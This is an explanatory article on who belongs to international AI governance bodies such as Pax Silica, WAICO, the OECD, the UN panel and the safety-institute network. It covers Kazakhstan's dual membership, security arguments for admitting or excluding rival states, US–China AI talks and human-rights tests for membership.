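# Who should take part in international AI governance: rival states, authoritarian governments, companies and the sharing of sensitive information

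## International AI bodies and who belongs to them

In international AI governance, states work together to set rules for artificial intelligence (AI) through treaties, standing organisations, summits and official talks. They use these to agree on principles, compare ways of testing AI models and bargain over access to the technology. No single organisation is in charge, and governments disagree about which states and companies should belong to the existing ones.

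Kazakhstan joined two rival groups within about three weeks in the summer of 2026. In late June its AI minister, Zhaslan Madiyev, signed the Pax Silica declaration in Washington, joining a US-led initiative to secure the minerals, chips, energy and data centres that AI depends on. On 16 July Kazakhstan and 28 other states signed the founding agreement of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), a Shanghai-based body that China's premier had proposed a year earlier.

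Kazakhstan, which has joined both the American and Chinese AI initiatives, needs technology from both countries. According to RUSI's *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives*, a commentary from a British defence think tank, Kazakhstan's two national supercomputers run on chips from the American company Nvidia, and the first was delayed because the country had to wait for a US export licence. China supplies other parts of its AI industry. Kazakhstan also has uranium to sell, and mined about 40 per cent of the world's total in 2025. The Times of Central Asia's *Kazakhstan’s Role in Pax Silica After WAICO* (2026) treats the double membership as typical of the country's long-standing policy of maintaining working relations with competing powers.

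On 14 August, Reuters reported that the US State Department had drafted a letter telling partners to choose between the American AI coalition and China. States that also signed up with China would lose their place in the coalition, according to the report, which The Jerusalem Post ran as *US to warn partners they cannot join AI coalition*. The department addressed the draft to the 35 signatories of the AI Opportunity Statement of June 2026, a looser US document. Without naming China, it wrote that "to be part of everything is to be part of nothing" and ruled out membership in "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own".

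It is unclear whether the State Department ever sent the letter. The draft was undated, Reuters could not find out when it would be sent, and the department declined to comment on it. A week later The Times of Central Asia wrote that the department had not publicly adopted the position. Kazakhstan kept both memberships, and on 22 October RUSI still counted it as the only one of Pax Silica's 25 signatories that also belonged to WAICO. Earlier that month the Kazakh arm of an American data-centre developer had signed an initial agreement to build in Kazakhstan.

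Two later events were probably not consequences of the draft, although they look like it. Ten Pax Silica members signed a further declaration in San Francisco on 15 November. Kazakhstan was not on the list in Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026), but neither were most of the 25 members. WAICO had grown from 29 members to 38 by 19 August, according to Stanciuc's *China's AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* (2026), but most of the month in which it grew had passed before anyone outside the US government knew of the letter.

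### The rights a seat can carry

How much harm a double membership could do depends on what a member gets to know and decide, and the word "member" leaves that open. An AI body, in the sense that matters here, is any standing organisation, treaty, summit series or official dialogue through which states deal with AI together. A seat is a place in such a body, and it may carry any of four rights:

- the right to be heard, which means speaking in meetings and proposing text;
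- the right to vote, which in a body that decides by consensus amounts to a right to block;
- the right to receive information, such as drafts, test results or warnings about a dangerous model;
- the right to inspect, which means sending people or instruments to check what another participant is doing.

A participant in an international body can have some rights and lack others. The United States is an observer at the Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 European states. When the council drafted its convention on AI, American diplomats sat in the committee, received the drafts and argued over the wording, but they had no vote. No member or observer in the committee gained a right to inspect anything.

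Voting rights and access to information carry different risks. A rival state can use a vote to stall a body for years without learning any secrets, and it can take sensitive information and leave without ever having a vote. In the draft letter, the State Department treated Pax Silica membership as one indivisible commitment and did not distinguish between these risks. The Times of Central Asia found the concern understandable, since Pax Silica exists partly to protect sensitive technology from undue access, but asked what Kazakhstan had agreed to do through WAICO. That is the better question, because whether two memberships conflict depends on the specific duties and disclosures involved, and in August 2026 few of either existed on the Chinese side.

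### How each body admits its members

The older AI bodies grew out of groups of rich democracies and inherited their admission practices. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which had 38 member states at the end of 2025, adopted AI principles in 2019. A state can join the OECD only after a long review of its laws and policies, and every existing member must agree. Endorsing the principles is much easier, and non-members such as Argentina and Brazil have done so.

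The OECD also hosts the Global Partnership on AI. Fifteen members launched it in 2020 as a group committed to human rights and shared democratic values. It had 29 members by July 2024, when it merged with the OECD's AI work to form a partnership of 44.

The G7 does not take applications for membership. Its members are Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, and the European Union (EU) takes part alongside them. In 2023, under Japan's presidency, the seven countries and the EU created the Hiroshima process and wrote its main product, a voluntary code of conduct for companies that develop advanced AI. Countries outside the G7 can support the code by joining a Friends Group, which had 49 countries and regions at its launch in May 2024.

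The Council of Europe's AI convention is a treaty that states can join in two ways. Members of the council, the EU and the non-member states that helped draft it may sign. Ten did so on the day it opened for signature in September 2024, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Israel and the EU. Any other state can join only after the convention is in force, and needs an invitation that every existing party has agreed to.

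Governments with AI safety institutes, which are public bodies that test advanced AI models and study their risks, have their own network. It began work in San Francisco in November 2024 with ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. In December 2025 the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping the word "safety". It is the smallest of the bodies described here apart from the G7, and one of the more technical. Its members run joint tests of models and compare their methods, so they can get information that they would not get at a summit.

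The host of each AI summit decides whom to invite. The United Kingdom held the first at Bletchley Park in November 2023, where 28 countries and the EU signed a declaration. The signatories included China, whose invitation had been disputed. South Korea, France and India have hosted the later ones. Governments can attend without signing, as the United States and the United Kingdom did in Paris in February 2025. The list of signatories to the Paris statement published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) has 60 entries, including China, Kazakhstan, the EU and the African Union Commission.

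Every state already has a seat at the United Nations (UN), so the question of which states to admit is mostly settled there. In August 2025 the General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325 without a vote, creating the Global Dialogue on AI Governance and the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The Dialogue meets annually, in Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027, and is open to all member states. The Panel has 40 experts, who serve in a personal capacity for three years. The Secretary-General proposes the experts and the Assembly appoints them, with no more than two from any one country.

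The consensus ended in February 2026, when the Assembly appointed the first panel by a vote of 117 to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. A government can thus be a full member of a body and still oppose what it does, which is different from being excluded.

China built WAICO outside the UN system, though with the UN's support. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reported that António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, attended the signing and told the conference that "every nation needs a seat at the table". Besides Kazakhstan, the founders include Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Brazil, Venezuela, Ethiopia and Cameroon, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026).

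According to the Chinese state news agency Xinhua's report of the signing, *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), the founding agreement makes WAICO an independent intergovernmental organisation committed to the purposes of the UN Charter. The report mentions no political condition for joining. This omission fits the doctrine of "digital sovereignty" that China filed at the UN in the same month, under which each country chooses its own path in digital technology.

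China's legislature ratified the WAICO agreement in November, according to *China Ratifies Its New World AI Cooperation Organization* (Mchunu, 2026), a blog post that relays a Foreign Ministry briefing. The ministry's spokesperson said WAICO had 38 founding members, described China as taking the lead in ratifying, and promised work towards the organisation's "physical operation". At that point WAICO had little beyond the signed agreement.

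Sources disagree about the founding members of Pax Silica. ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026), a timeline by an American technology-policy think tank, counts seven signatories at the launch in December 2025: Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica*, from a Spanish think tank, also includes the Netherlands and the United Arab Emirates among the founders, and lists Taiwan, Canada, the EU and the OECD as guests. The two lists probably differ because not everyone at the founding summit signed there. Although initially a guest, the EU signed on 25 June 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026). By August, ITIF counted 25 signatories.

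No public rule sets out what a state must do to join the coalition. Jacob Helberg, the US official in charge, said in a June interview, published as Prokerala's *AI security* (2026), that it would expand "in a way that we think makes sense for the group". In practice the coalition has admitted states with minerals, money, chip factories or engineers. It has no values test, and Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, whose rulers inherit power, signed the San Francisco declaration alongside Japan and Australia.

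The wider group of 35 signed the Opportunity Statement, which is more a statement of policy than of principle. *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026), from the regulatory news service MLex, summarises it as a commitment to pro-growth policies over strict regulation of AI.

Neither of the two newest groups makes membership depend on how a government treats its citizens, but they differ on exclusivity. China has said that WAICO welcomes more members and has announced no bar on states that also work with the United States, whereas the State Department's draft would let states remain members only if they do not belong to a rival group.

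### A study of fifteen instruments

A month before the signing in Shanghai, Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, tried to put the differences between AI bodies into numbers. They chose fifteen instruments and institutions, classified how each admits members, and read its founding text for the emphasis it places on seven families of principles. Each family received 0, 0.5 or 1. Five of the seven go into a single index:

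orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety)

A negative score means a text leans towards rights and safety, and a positive score means it leans towards sovereignty and development. The researchers also scored breadth of membership from 0 (closed) to 1 (open to all states), and gave each body up to five points for formal structure, one each for a published charter, permanent staff, its own funding, decision-making rules and a settled list of members. Six of the fifteen cases show the range of scores.

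| Instrument | Entry rule | Orientation | Breadth | Machinery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | regional | −2.0 | 0.33 | 5 |
| Council of Europe convention | values test | −1.5 | 0.40 | 4 |
| Network of AI safety institutes | values test | −1.0 | 0.25 | 3 |
| UN panel and Global Dialogue | open to all | 0.0 | 1.00 | 3 |
| BRICS statement on AI | club | +2.0 | 0.40 | 1 |
| WAICO, as proposed | open to all | +2.0 | 1.00 | 1 |

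(BRICS is a group of large emerging economies that includes Brazil, Russia, India and China.)

Guey and colleagues' main finding is that no existing multilateral body had all three of these features: membership open to every state, no values test, and an agenda that puts development first. WAICO's design combines them, and the only initiative close to it was a declaration that China itself had issued in 2023. Guey and colleagues conclude that a second pole is forming in AI governance around sovereignty and development, and that WAICO is the first organisation built to anchor it. They add that WAICO had the least developed means of acting on its ambitions.

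There are reasons to be cautious about these numbers. The fifteen cases are a small, hand-picked sample, and an earlier inventory found more than a hundred institutions in the field. The scores rest on the researchers' judgement, and the researchers did not test whether independent coders would reach the same scores. They coded WAICO from Chinese statements of intent, before a founding agreement existed, and compared those with negotiated legal texts, which tend to be narrower. Three of the five authors work in an engineering department at Tsinghua University in Beijing, and a fourth works in its school of social sciences. These affiliations don't justify dismissing the coding, but they are a reason to check it, and the researchers have published it in full.

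The index is also skewed towards positive scores. Three families add to it and two subtract, so it runs from −2 to +3, and a text that gave full weight to all five would score +1. The EU AI Act's −2 and WAICO's +2 are therefore not equally extreme. The EU AI Act has the lowest possible score, while WAICO is one point below the maximum, and its score could still include a full point for safety.

The omission of Pax Silica from the study's fifteen cases is a more serious problem for the picture of two poles. Pax Silica, six months old when the draft appeared, is a US-led club with no values test and an agenda of growth and supply chains, so it would have been hard to place. The study also describes the Western-led bodies as limiting membership by shared values, but its table classifies only four of the eight Western and like-minded cases that way. The link the study found between screening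 members for values and concern for rights and safety may hold for the bodies of 2019 to 2024, but it does not describe what the United States has been building since.

Guey and colleagues wrote down in advance what would count against their reading. They expected WAICO's members to come mainly from developing countries missing from the Western bodies, its founding arrangements to impose no political condition, and its membership to overlap little with that of the Global Partnership on AI. The publicly named founders fit the first expectation reasonably well, and the reported terms of the agreement fit the second. The third has at least one sizeable exception, Brazil, which belongs to both organisations.

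### What these bodies can compel

Membership matters more in a body that can compel action, and few of these bodies can. Of the fifteen instruments in the study, the EU AI Act grants by far the strongest powers. It lets the European Commission demand documents from providers of general-purpose AI models, evaluate the models itself, and fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. But the Act is the law of a union of 27 states. It binds companies that do business there, excludes military and national-security uses, and gives no government the right to inspect another government's AI projects.

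The Council of Europe convention binds the states that ratify it and requires them to report to a conference of the parties on what they have done. It provides for no international inspectors, and parties may exclude their national-security activities. The OECD's principles and the G7's code are voluntary. The UN panel writes scientific assessments, which must not prescribe policy under resolution 79/325. Neither the panel nor the Global Dialogue may take up military AI. Members of the institutes' network examine frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time), but the network itself cannot order a company to hand over a model.

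Pax Silica is non-binding. In *The US is about to tell 35 countries to choose*, Stanciuc (2026) interprets the draft letter as an attempt to fix this weakness. The San Francisco declaration proposes five working groups, including one on technology security, and defines the sensitive technologies its signatories want to protect, including know-how and production processes. But it still creates no treaty-like obligations, as Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026) points out. The real pressure on a country like Kazakhstan comes from US export licences for chips, which the American government grants or refuses under its own law, with or without a coalition.

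As for WAICO, the published accounts of its founding agreement list aims and no powers of enforcement.

None of these bodies can license the training of a frontier model or send inspectors into a member state's data centres. Much of the dispute over membership is therefore about organisations that do not exist yet, such as an agency that would check whether states keep a promise to limit their AI systems, or an authority whose permission a developer would need. In the bodies of 2026, a hostile or repressive government can slow negotiations over a text, gain some respectability and learn whatever the other members choose to share. In a body with inspectors, it could also learn things that the other members would rather keep from it, and they could learn similar things about it.

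## Rival powers: security arguments for and against a seat

A state's security interest is its interest in protecting its territory, people and institutions from attack or coercion, and in keeping the means to do so. Governments often stretch the term to cover commercial advantage. Security and commercial interests are hard to separate in AI because banks and armies use the same chips and models.

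A rival state is one that another state treats as a strategic competitor, whatever its form of government. Many authoritarian governments, meaning those that voters cannot remove through free and fair elections, are nobody's rival. The United States treats Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, both in Pax Silica, as partners. In the 1980s, it treated Japan, a democratic ally, as a competitor in semiconductors.

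China is both authoritarian and a rival of the United States, and people often conflate the two when they argue about it. The security case against a seat rests on rivalry alone, since the fear that China would use what it learned to strengthen its navy would apply equally to a democratic rival with a navy.

### Absolute and relative gains

Cooperation brings a state an absolute gain when it leaves that state better off than before. It brings a relative gain when the state also pulls ahead of its partner. A shared method for preventing AI accidents could make two countries safer and still help one of them more, because that country had more to learn. Joseph Grieco, an American political scientist, put the problem into a formula in *Anarchy and the Limits of Cooperation* (1988):

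U = V − k(W − V)

The value a state places on a deal can be written as U = V − k(W − V), where V is what it gains, W is what its partner gains, and k is how much it minds the partner gaining more. Suppose an exchange of testing methods is worth 4 to the United States and 10 to China. If k is 0.5, the United States values the deal at 4 − 0.5 × 6 = 1 and takes part. If k is 1, it values the deal at −2 and stays away, although the exchange would have made it safer.

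These numbers are invented, but the formula helps show where the two sides disagree. People who want rivals admitted tend to think V is large, because an AI disaster could hit everyone, while their opponents tend to think k is high.

Robert Powell argued in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory* (1991) that states worry about a rival's larger gain when the rival could turn it into force against them and could use that force with few losses. By that reasoning, states should worry about sharing a description of how a model finds flaws in software, but not about setting up an emergency phone line between two capitals. Duncan Snidal, also in 1991, found that the concern fades as the number of states grows, since a state that refuses a deal falls behind the others that accept. That is less reassuring for AI, where two countries are well ahead of the rest.

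### The case for admission

The argument for giving a rival a seat needs three premises:

- some AI risks cross borders;
- the rival's AI systems can cause them;
- a seat can change what the rival does.

Hardly anyone disputes that some AI risks cross borders. Once a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system), people in any country can copy and use it. A pathogen designed with a model's help would spread like any other. But a risk that crosses borders doesn't always require a joint body. States deal with most foreign hackers by repairing their own software, without offering the hackers' government a seat on such a body.

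That objection is right about fraud and ordinary cybercrime. It is much weaker where defence is slow or where one failure would be disastrous, as with an engineered pandemic or an AI system that its developers could no longer control. The premise therefore supports talks with a rival about a short list of extreme risks, but gives little reason to admit the rival to a body that deals with AI in general.

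Some of the evidence that a rival's systems can do harm abroad comes from American officials. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that attackers were using "dangerous" Chinese models in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report. An advocate of admission would treat this as a reason to give China a seat, but Bessent said that the best defence was for American laboratories to keep their lead.

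A lead does not remove this danger, though. A model that can help someone make a pathogen is dangerous even if a better one exists in the United States. Holding a rival back by a year delays its access to such a model, which is useful if somebody uses the year to prepare.

The premise that a seat can change a rival's conduct is the weakest of the three. With a seat, the rival might learn of a hazard that it would want to avoid anyway, trade its own restraint for someone else's, or receive a warning that stops it from mistaking an accident for an attack. But George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996) that states mostly keep their treaties because they mostly sign treaties that require little of them. If so, a rival's signature may show only what the rival already meant to do.

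However, some useful changes require no sacrifice. Two governments that both fear an accidental war benefit from a working emergency line, and neither can set one up alone. This argument doesn't apply to a promise to stop training a model that might win a race. A rival would have strong reasons to break that promise, and a seat with only the right to be heard would not help others detect the violation.

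### The case for exclusion

The opposing argument also has three premises:

- the rival would gain more from the seat than the states that admit it;
- it would not keep its promises;
- it would use the talks to slow others down.

A state that is behind in AI usually has more to learn from an exchange than the state ahead of it. This is a problem even when the exchange is about safety, because safety work can also reveal or improve what models can do. A list of dangerous-capability tests shows what the leading developers think their models may soon do. Researchers developed reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's judgements, partly to make AI follow human wishes, but it also made chatbots good enough to sell.

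But a leading state also benefits when a rival adopts a technique that prevents accidents, for the same reason that American officials considered helping the Soviet Union secure its nuclear weapons. How much a rival gains also depends on which rights come with the seat. The objection that a seat would help a rival is strong if the seat includes a right to receive test results, but weak if it only includes a right to make speeches.

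Sceptics can point to China's record on promises. In 2015 Xi Jinping and Barack Obama agreed that neither government would steal trade secrets by hacking for commercial gain. The security company FireEye reported in 2016 that intrusions by Chinese groups had fallen, although the fall had begun in 2014, before the deal. In November 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior official at the US National Security Agency, said that China had gone back on it. The Soviet Union committed a worse breach when it joined the 1972 convention banning biological weapons and ran a huge secret programme to make them.

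Excluding a rival does not solve the problem of cheating, because a rival that has promised nothing can do openly what it would otherwise have done in secret. A broken promise does most harm when the other side relied on it and lowered its guard. That is a good reason not to rely on promises that nobody can check, but not much of a reason to refuse to talk. China can also point to American withdrawals from agreements, such as the 2018 withdrawal from the nuclear deal with Iran, which came while international inspectors were still reporting that Iran was complying.

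A rival with a vote can slow others down by stalling a text or demanding concessions for its cooperation, such as looser controls on chips. There is a partial precedent in the trade truce between the United States and China. As part of that truce, in November 2025 the United States suspended for a year a rule that extended its export controls to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies. That bargain was about trade, but a government anxious to keep AI talks going might make similar concessions.

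Restricting a rival's access to AI technology does not have to prevent talks with it. On 16 November 2026, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad. Donald Trump was due to meet Xi Jinping in Shenzhen three days later, and the meeting went ahead.

### The invitation to Bletchley Park

The British government had to choose between these arguments in 2023. In September James Cleverly, then foreign secretary, confirmed that China would receive an invitation to the AI summit at Bletchley Park. The timing was awkward. Newspapers had just revealed that police had arrested a parliamentary researcher on suspicion of spying for China, which the researcher denied. (Prosecutors dropped the case two years later.)

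Liz Truss, a former prime minister, wrote to Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, asking him to withdraw China's invitation. She argued that Beijing saw AI as a tool of state control and national security, and that no reasonable person could expect it to honour agreements made at such a summit.

Cleverly answered that Britain could not protect its public from AI while shutting out one of the leading AI nations. Sunak said in a speech a week before the summit that there could be "no serious strategy for AI" without at least trying to engage all the leading powers. He was claiming that China's systems mattered, but by saying "at least trying" he avoided promising that a seat would change how China behaved.

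China sent Wu Zhaohui, its vice-minister of science and technology, who told the opening session that all countries, whatever their size, had equal rights to develop and use AI. China then signed the Bletchley Declaration with the other governments present. The signatories recognised that frontier AI could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm, and that many of its risks were international. They resolved to identify shared risks and develop their own policies in response. They set no limits, deadlines or checks, which left China so little to break that Truss's prediction was almost impossible to test.

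On the second day Sunak met a smaller group of governments and company heads, without China. Ministers had said beforehand that some sessions would be for like-minded countries only. The EU, several leading developers and ten countries, not including China, backed a plan for governments to take part in testing new models before and after release.

Britain let China speak and influence the wording of a declaration that needed its agreement, but gave it no place in the work that might produce test results. This was a sensible way to deal with the fear that a rival would gain more, since discussing the declaration revealed little. The drawback was that China's own developers stayed outside the testing plan.

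It is hard to tell whether the seat at Bletchley changed what China did. China attended the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, but did not sign the ministers' statement. In December 2024 seventeen Chinese companies signed a set of safety commitments, and in early 2025 Chinese institutions formed an association to engage with foreign AI safety institutes. Both steps are consistent with what supporters of inviting China had hoped for. But China had published its own plan for global AI governance two weeks before Bletchley, so it was probably already moving toward such steps.

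### Official talks between the United States and China

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in California in November 2023 to open government talks on AI. Their officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The American delegation came from the White House, the State Department and the Commerce Department. China's foreign ministry led a delegation that included officials from the country's technology and planning ministries.

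The two governments published separate accounts of the meeting and no joint statement. The White House said it had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China. Beijing said it had objected to American restrictions on its AI industry. They set no date for another round, and none took place before Biden left office. China had used a meeting about risk to complain about chip restrictions, as advocates of exclusion would expect, but it gained nothing by doing so.

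Talks between the two leaders produced a more definite result. In Lima on 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that human beings should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments published the commitment in nearly the same words. The United States, the United Kingdom and France had already made similar commitments, and in May 2024 Paul Dean, an American arms-control official, had publicly urged China and Russia to match them.

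This is the best evidence so far that talks can change China's official position, but it is modest. Outsiders cannot check how a nuclear command system works, and there is no sign that Beijing had wanted to let a machine make the decision.

Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, credits Trump and Xi's May 2026 summit in Beijing and a second meeting that September with an agreement to improve communication on AI risks, without separating what each contributed. The May summit led to a Board of Trade to negotiate tariff cuts, and the specific commitments on AI date from September.

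By then AI had become part of the trade negotiations. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), a Xinhua report from 21 September, described candid and constructive exchanges on AI during trade consultations. CNA's *US Treasury chief says meeting with China on trade, AI 'very successful'* (2026) reported that Bessent, who led the American side, called the meeting "very successful". Using the same negotiators for both subjects makes it easier to arrange meetings, and easier for either side to offer a concession on safety in return for one on chips or tariffs.

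After Xi's state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September, the US and China announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported that the dialogue would cover AI's risks and benefits and hold its next round in November. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported that the two countries would also speed up work on military crisis communications.

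Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), of a Californian think tank, had a different impression, writing in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit* that the summit had ended without a formal AI agreement. This may be because their post appeared on the afternoon of 25 September in Washington, before the White House published its *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the visit late that night. In any case, the governments announced a plan to talk, with no treaty or signed text.

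The United States and China used different names for the new body. The White House called it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026) and said that the leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). Xinhua's announcement kept to "artificial intelligence", as did Chinese officials in the following weeks.

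Chinese officials also seemed to want more from the talks than the Americans did. Xinhua's Japanese-language *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部* (2026) quoted a foreign ministry spokesperson who was ready to continue the dialogue but wanted the UN to have the central role in governing AI. Foreign minister Wang Yi said in October that the two countries should go beyond guarding against risks and discuss "globally applicable rules and standards", according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). On the eve of the November summit, Bessent described a narrower purpose in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The dialogue in Shenzhen was to share testing methods and create a direct line for alerts about serious incidents, while the two countries went on competing.

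Britain withheld testing methods from China at Bletchley, and the network of AI safety institutes still shares them only among its members. Sharing them with China would be the first serious test of the claim that a rival gains more from such exchanges.

It is unclear whether the November session took place. Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. Neither Bessent's public account of that meeting nor China's official one mentions a separate session of the dialogue, a shared testing method or a working incident line.

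Bessent did report an agreement on military AI. He told CNBC the next day that the leaders had agreed that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" made by the technology, and that it should not act autonomously in "major military actions". Later in the interview, he described the commitment as covering only the launch of a "major military operation". Under that narrower commitment, a general could approve an attack and leave the rest to machines, including a drone's choice of target. A commitment covering every military decision would require human involvement in that choice too.

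The Chinese account is vaguer. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026) republished Xinhua's report of the meeting, in which Xi called on both countries to guard against AI's security risks and keep AI under human control. His reported remarks on AI do not mention military decisions, and the report presents them as his own position, not as an agreement between the two leaders. According to the report, Trump asked for more cooperation on farm products, energy and "super intelligence".

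The two governments had published matching words in Lima, but in Shenzhen the evidence for a military commitment was an American minister's television interview, which a Chinese text did not confirm. Until Beijing itself states the commitment, it is safer to treat it as an American description of a conversation. The leaders had another chance to settle the matter in December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

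Meanwhile, China was objecting to its exclusion from Pax Silica. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, a reporter asked about the group's San Francisco declaration, and foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning replied that nobody should draw ideological lines in AI or form closed, exclusive circles (曾, 2026, *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通*, China News Service). By then the United States was keeping China out of Pax Silica while meeting with it in another AI body, which is consistent provided the two bodies share different things.

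### Building a lead first

Some people who would eventually give China a seat want democracies to get well ahead before they offer one. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, argued for this in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), calling it an "entente strategy". A coalition of democracies would secure its supply of chips, develop AI quickly and keep chips and chip-making machines from its adversaries. It would use AI to gain military superiority, and share the economic benefits with countries that supported it. As more countries joined, the remaining adversaries would become isolated, until they were better off accepting the coalition's terms than competing with it.

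*The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) gave another reason for wanting a lead. Amodei argued that withholding chips could slow authoritarian states by a few years, giving democracies time to build powerful AI more carefully. Amodei was sceptical of most international cooperation on AI but made an exception for biological weapons, reasoning that dictators do not want a bioterrorist attack either.

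The plan addresses the problem of relative gains by trying to ensure that any gap favours the democracies. It also addresses the worry that states will break their promises, since a strong coalition would have something to withhold from a state that cheated. Amodei's company would benefit from weaker Chinese competition, which is a reason to examine the argument closely but does not refute it.

The plan depends on the lead lasting, on companies in the leading countries using it for caution instead of racing one another, and on the adversary waiting. A government that reads about a plan to achieve military superiority over it has strong reasons to speed up its own work, steal the technology or attack the project. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang predicted that states would sabotage a rival's attempt to gain decisive power through AI, and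 hoped that the threat of sabotage would deter such attempts.

*The Manhattan Trap* (2025), by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, went further, arguing that a race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, defeats its own purpose. A state would race because it believes that superintelligence would give its owner overwhelming power. But if that is true, a rival that is about to lose has a strong motive to start a war, and the state may lose control of a system that powerful if it builds it in a hurry. Even if the state kept control, so much power in a few hands could destroy the democracy the state set out to protect.

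Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two powers face a trust dilemma, in which each would prefer restraint if it could be confident of the other's. Some invented payoffs show how this works:

| A state's choice | The other restrains itself | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| Restraint | 4 | 0 |
| Racing | 3 | 1 |

Let p be the probability that the other state will restrain itself. Restraint is then worth 4p on average, and racing is worth 3p + (1 − p), or 2p + 1. Restraint is better when p is above one half. Talks can raise p, and inspection can raise it more.

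Now suppose that winning the race alone is worth 5 instead of 3. Racing is then worth 4p + 1, which is more than 4p whatever the other state does. Reassurance therefore won't stop a state that cares only about these payoffs from racing. Only penalties or rewards large enough to change the payoffs would.

Much of the disagreement therefore depends on the technical question of whether the winner of a race could control the AI it had built. Amodei's plan makes most sense if a careful leader probably could. If nobody could, a lead is worth much less, and waiting to negotiate wastes time that both sides need to work out how to check each other's promises.

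American policy in late 2026 resembled Amodei's plan in part. Bessent wanted to keep the lead, defended the limits on chips and thought China was "probably many years behind" in building its own chip industry. But the United States started talks with China without waiting for a larger lead. If it was already negotiating from strength, this had produced little visible result by the end of November, since none of the two governments' published commitments required China to give up anything it was known to want.

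## Human-rights records as a test for membership

Apart from the security case against rivals, one objection to including governments that abuse their own people is that AI could help them do it. A values test addresses this objection by admitting only states committed to stated principles such as democracy or human rights.

People who call for a values test may mean any of three tests:

- form of government, meaning whether voters can remove their rulers;
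- the general human-rights record, which covers matters such as torture, political prisoners and the treatment of minorities;
- the use of AI for repression, meaning whether a government uses AI to track, censor or punish people for their opinions, religion or ethnicity.

China fails all three tests, which may be why people rarely separate them. The Communist Party faces no competitive national election. In August 2022 the UN human-rights office concluded that China's detention of Uyghurs and other Muslims in Xinjiang may amount to crimes against humanity. As for AI, Human Rights Watch obtained a police app from Xinjiang and reported in *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019) that the system behind it flagged people to officers for reasons such as using too much electricity.

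The United Arab Emirates, an American partner and a member of Pax Silica, is a harder case. It fails the first test because its rulers inherit power, and it does badly on the second. In 2018 a court there sentenced the human-rights campaigner Ahmed Mansoor to ten years in prison for what he had posted online. The third test is difficult to apply because there is little public evidence of how the security services use AI against critics, and the country has no free press to investigate. Dubai's police do run a network of cameras with facial recognition, and The New York Times reported in 2019 that American officials considered ToTok, a popular Emirati messaging app, a spying tool.

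India passes the first test on most readings. Voters took away the ruling party's parliamentary majority in 2024, although the V-Dem Institute, a Swedish research centre that rates political systems, has classed the country as an "electoral autocracy" since 2021. Freedom House, an American organisation that rates political rights and civil liberties, calls it "partly free". After deadly riots in Delhi in 2020, the home minister told parliament that police had identified more than 1,100 people with facial recognition, using photographs from voter cards and driving licences. Diya (2024), in *How Authoritarian Value Systems Undermine Global AI Governance*, reports that after Google's chatbot answered a question about whether the prime minister, Narendra Modi, was a fascist, the government advised companies to ask permission before releasing "unreliable" AI models. It dropped the permission requirement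 within weeks.

| Government | Form of government | General record | AI for repression |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | fails | fails | fails, with detailed evidence |
| United Arab Emirates | fails | fails | probably fails, with little evidence |
| India | passes, though V-Dem disagrees | mixed | mixed |

The first test separates India from the other two countries, but it would also admit an elected government that used AI to persecute a minority. The third test is closest to what an AI body deals with. It also has the practical advantage that a repressive government might conceivably pass it, since a monarch can stop using AI against dissidents without giving up the throne.

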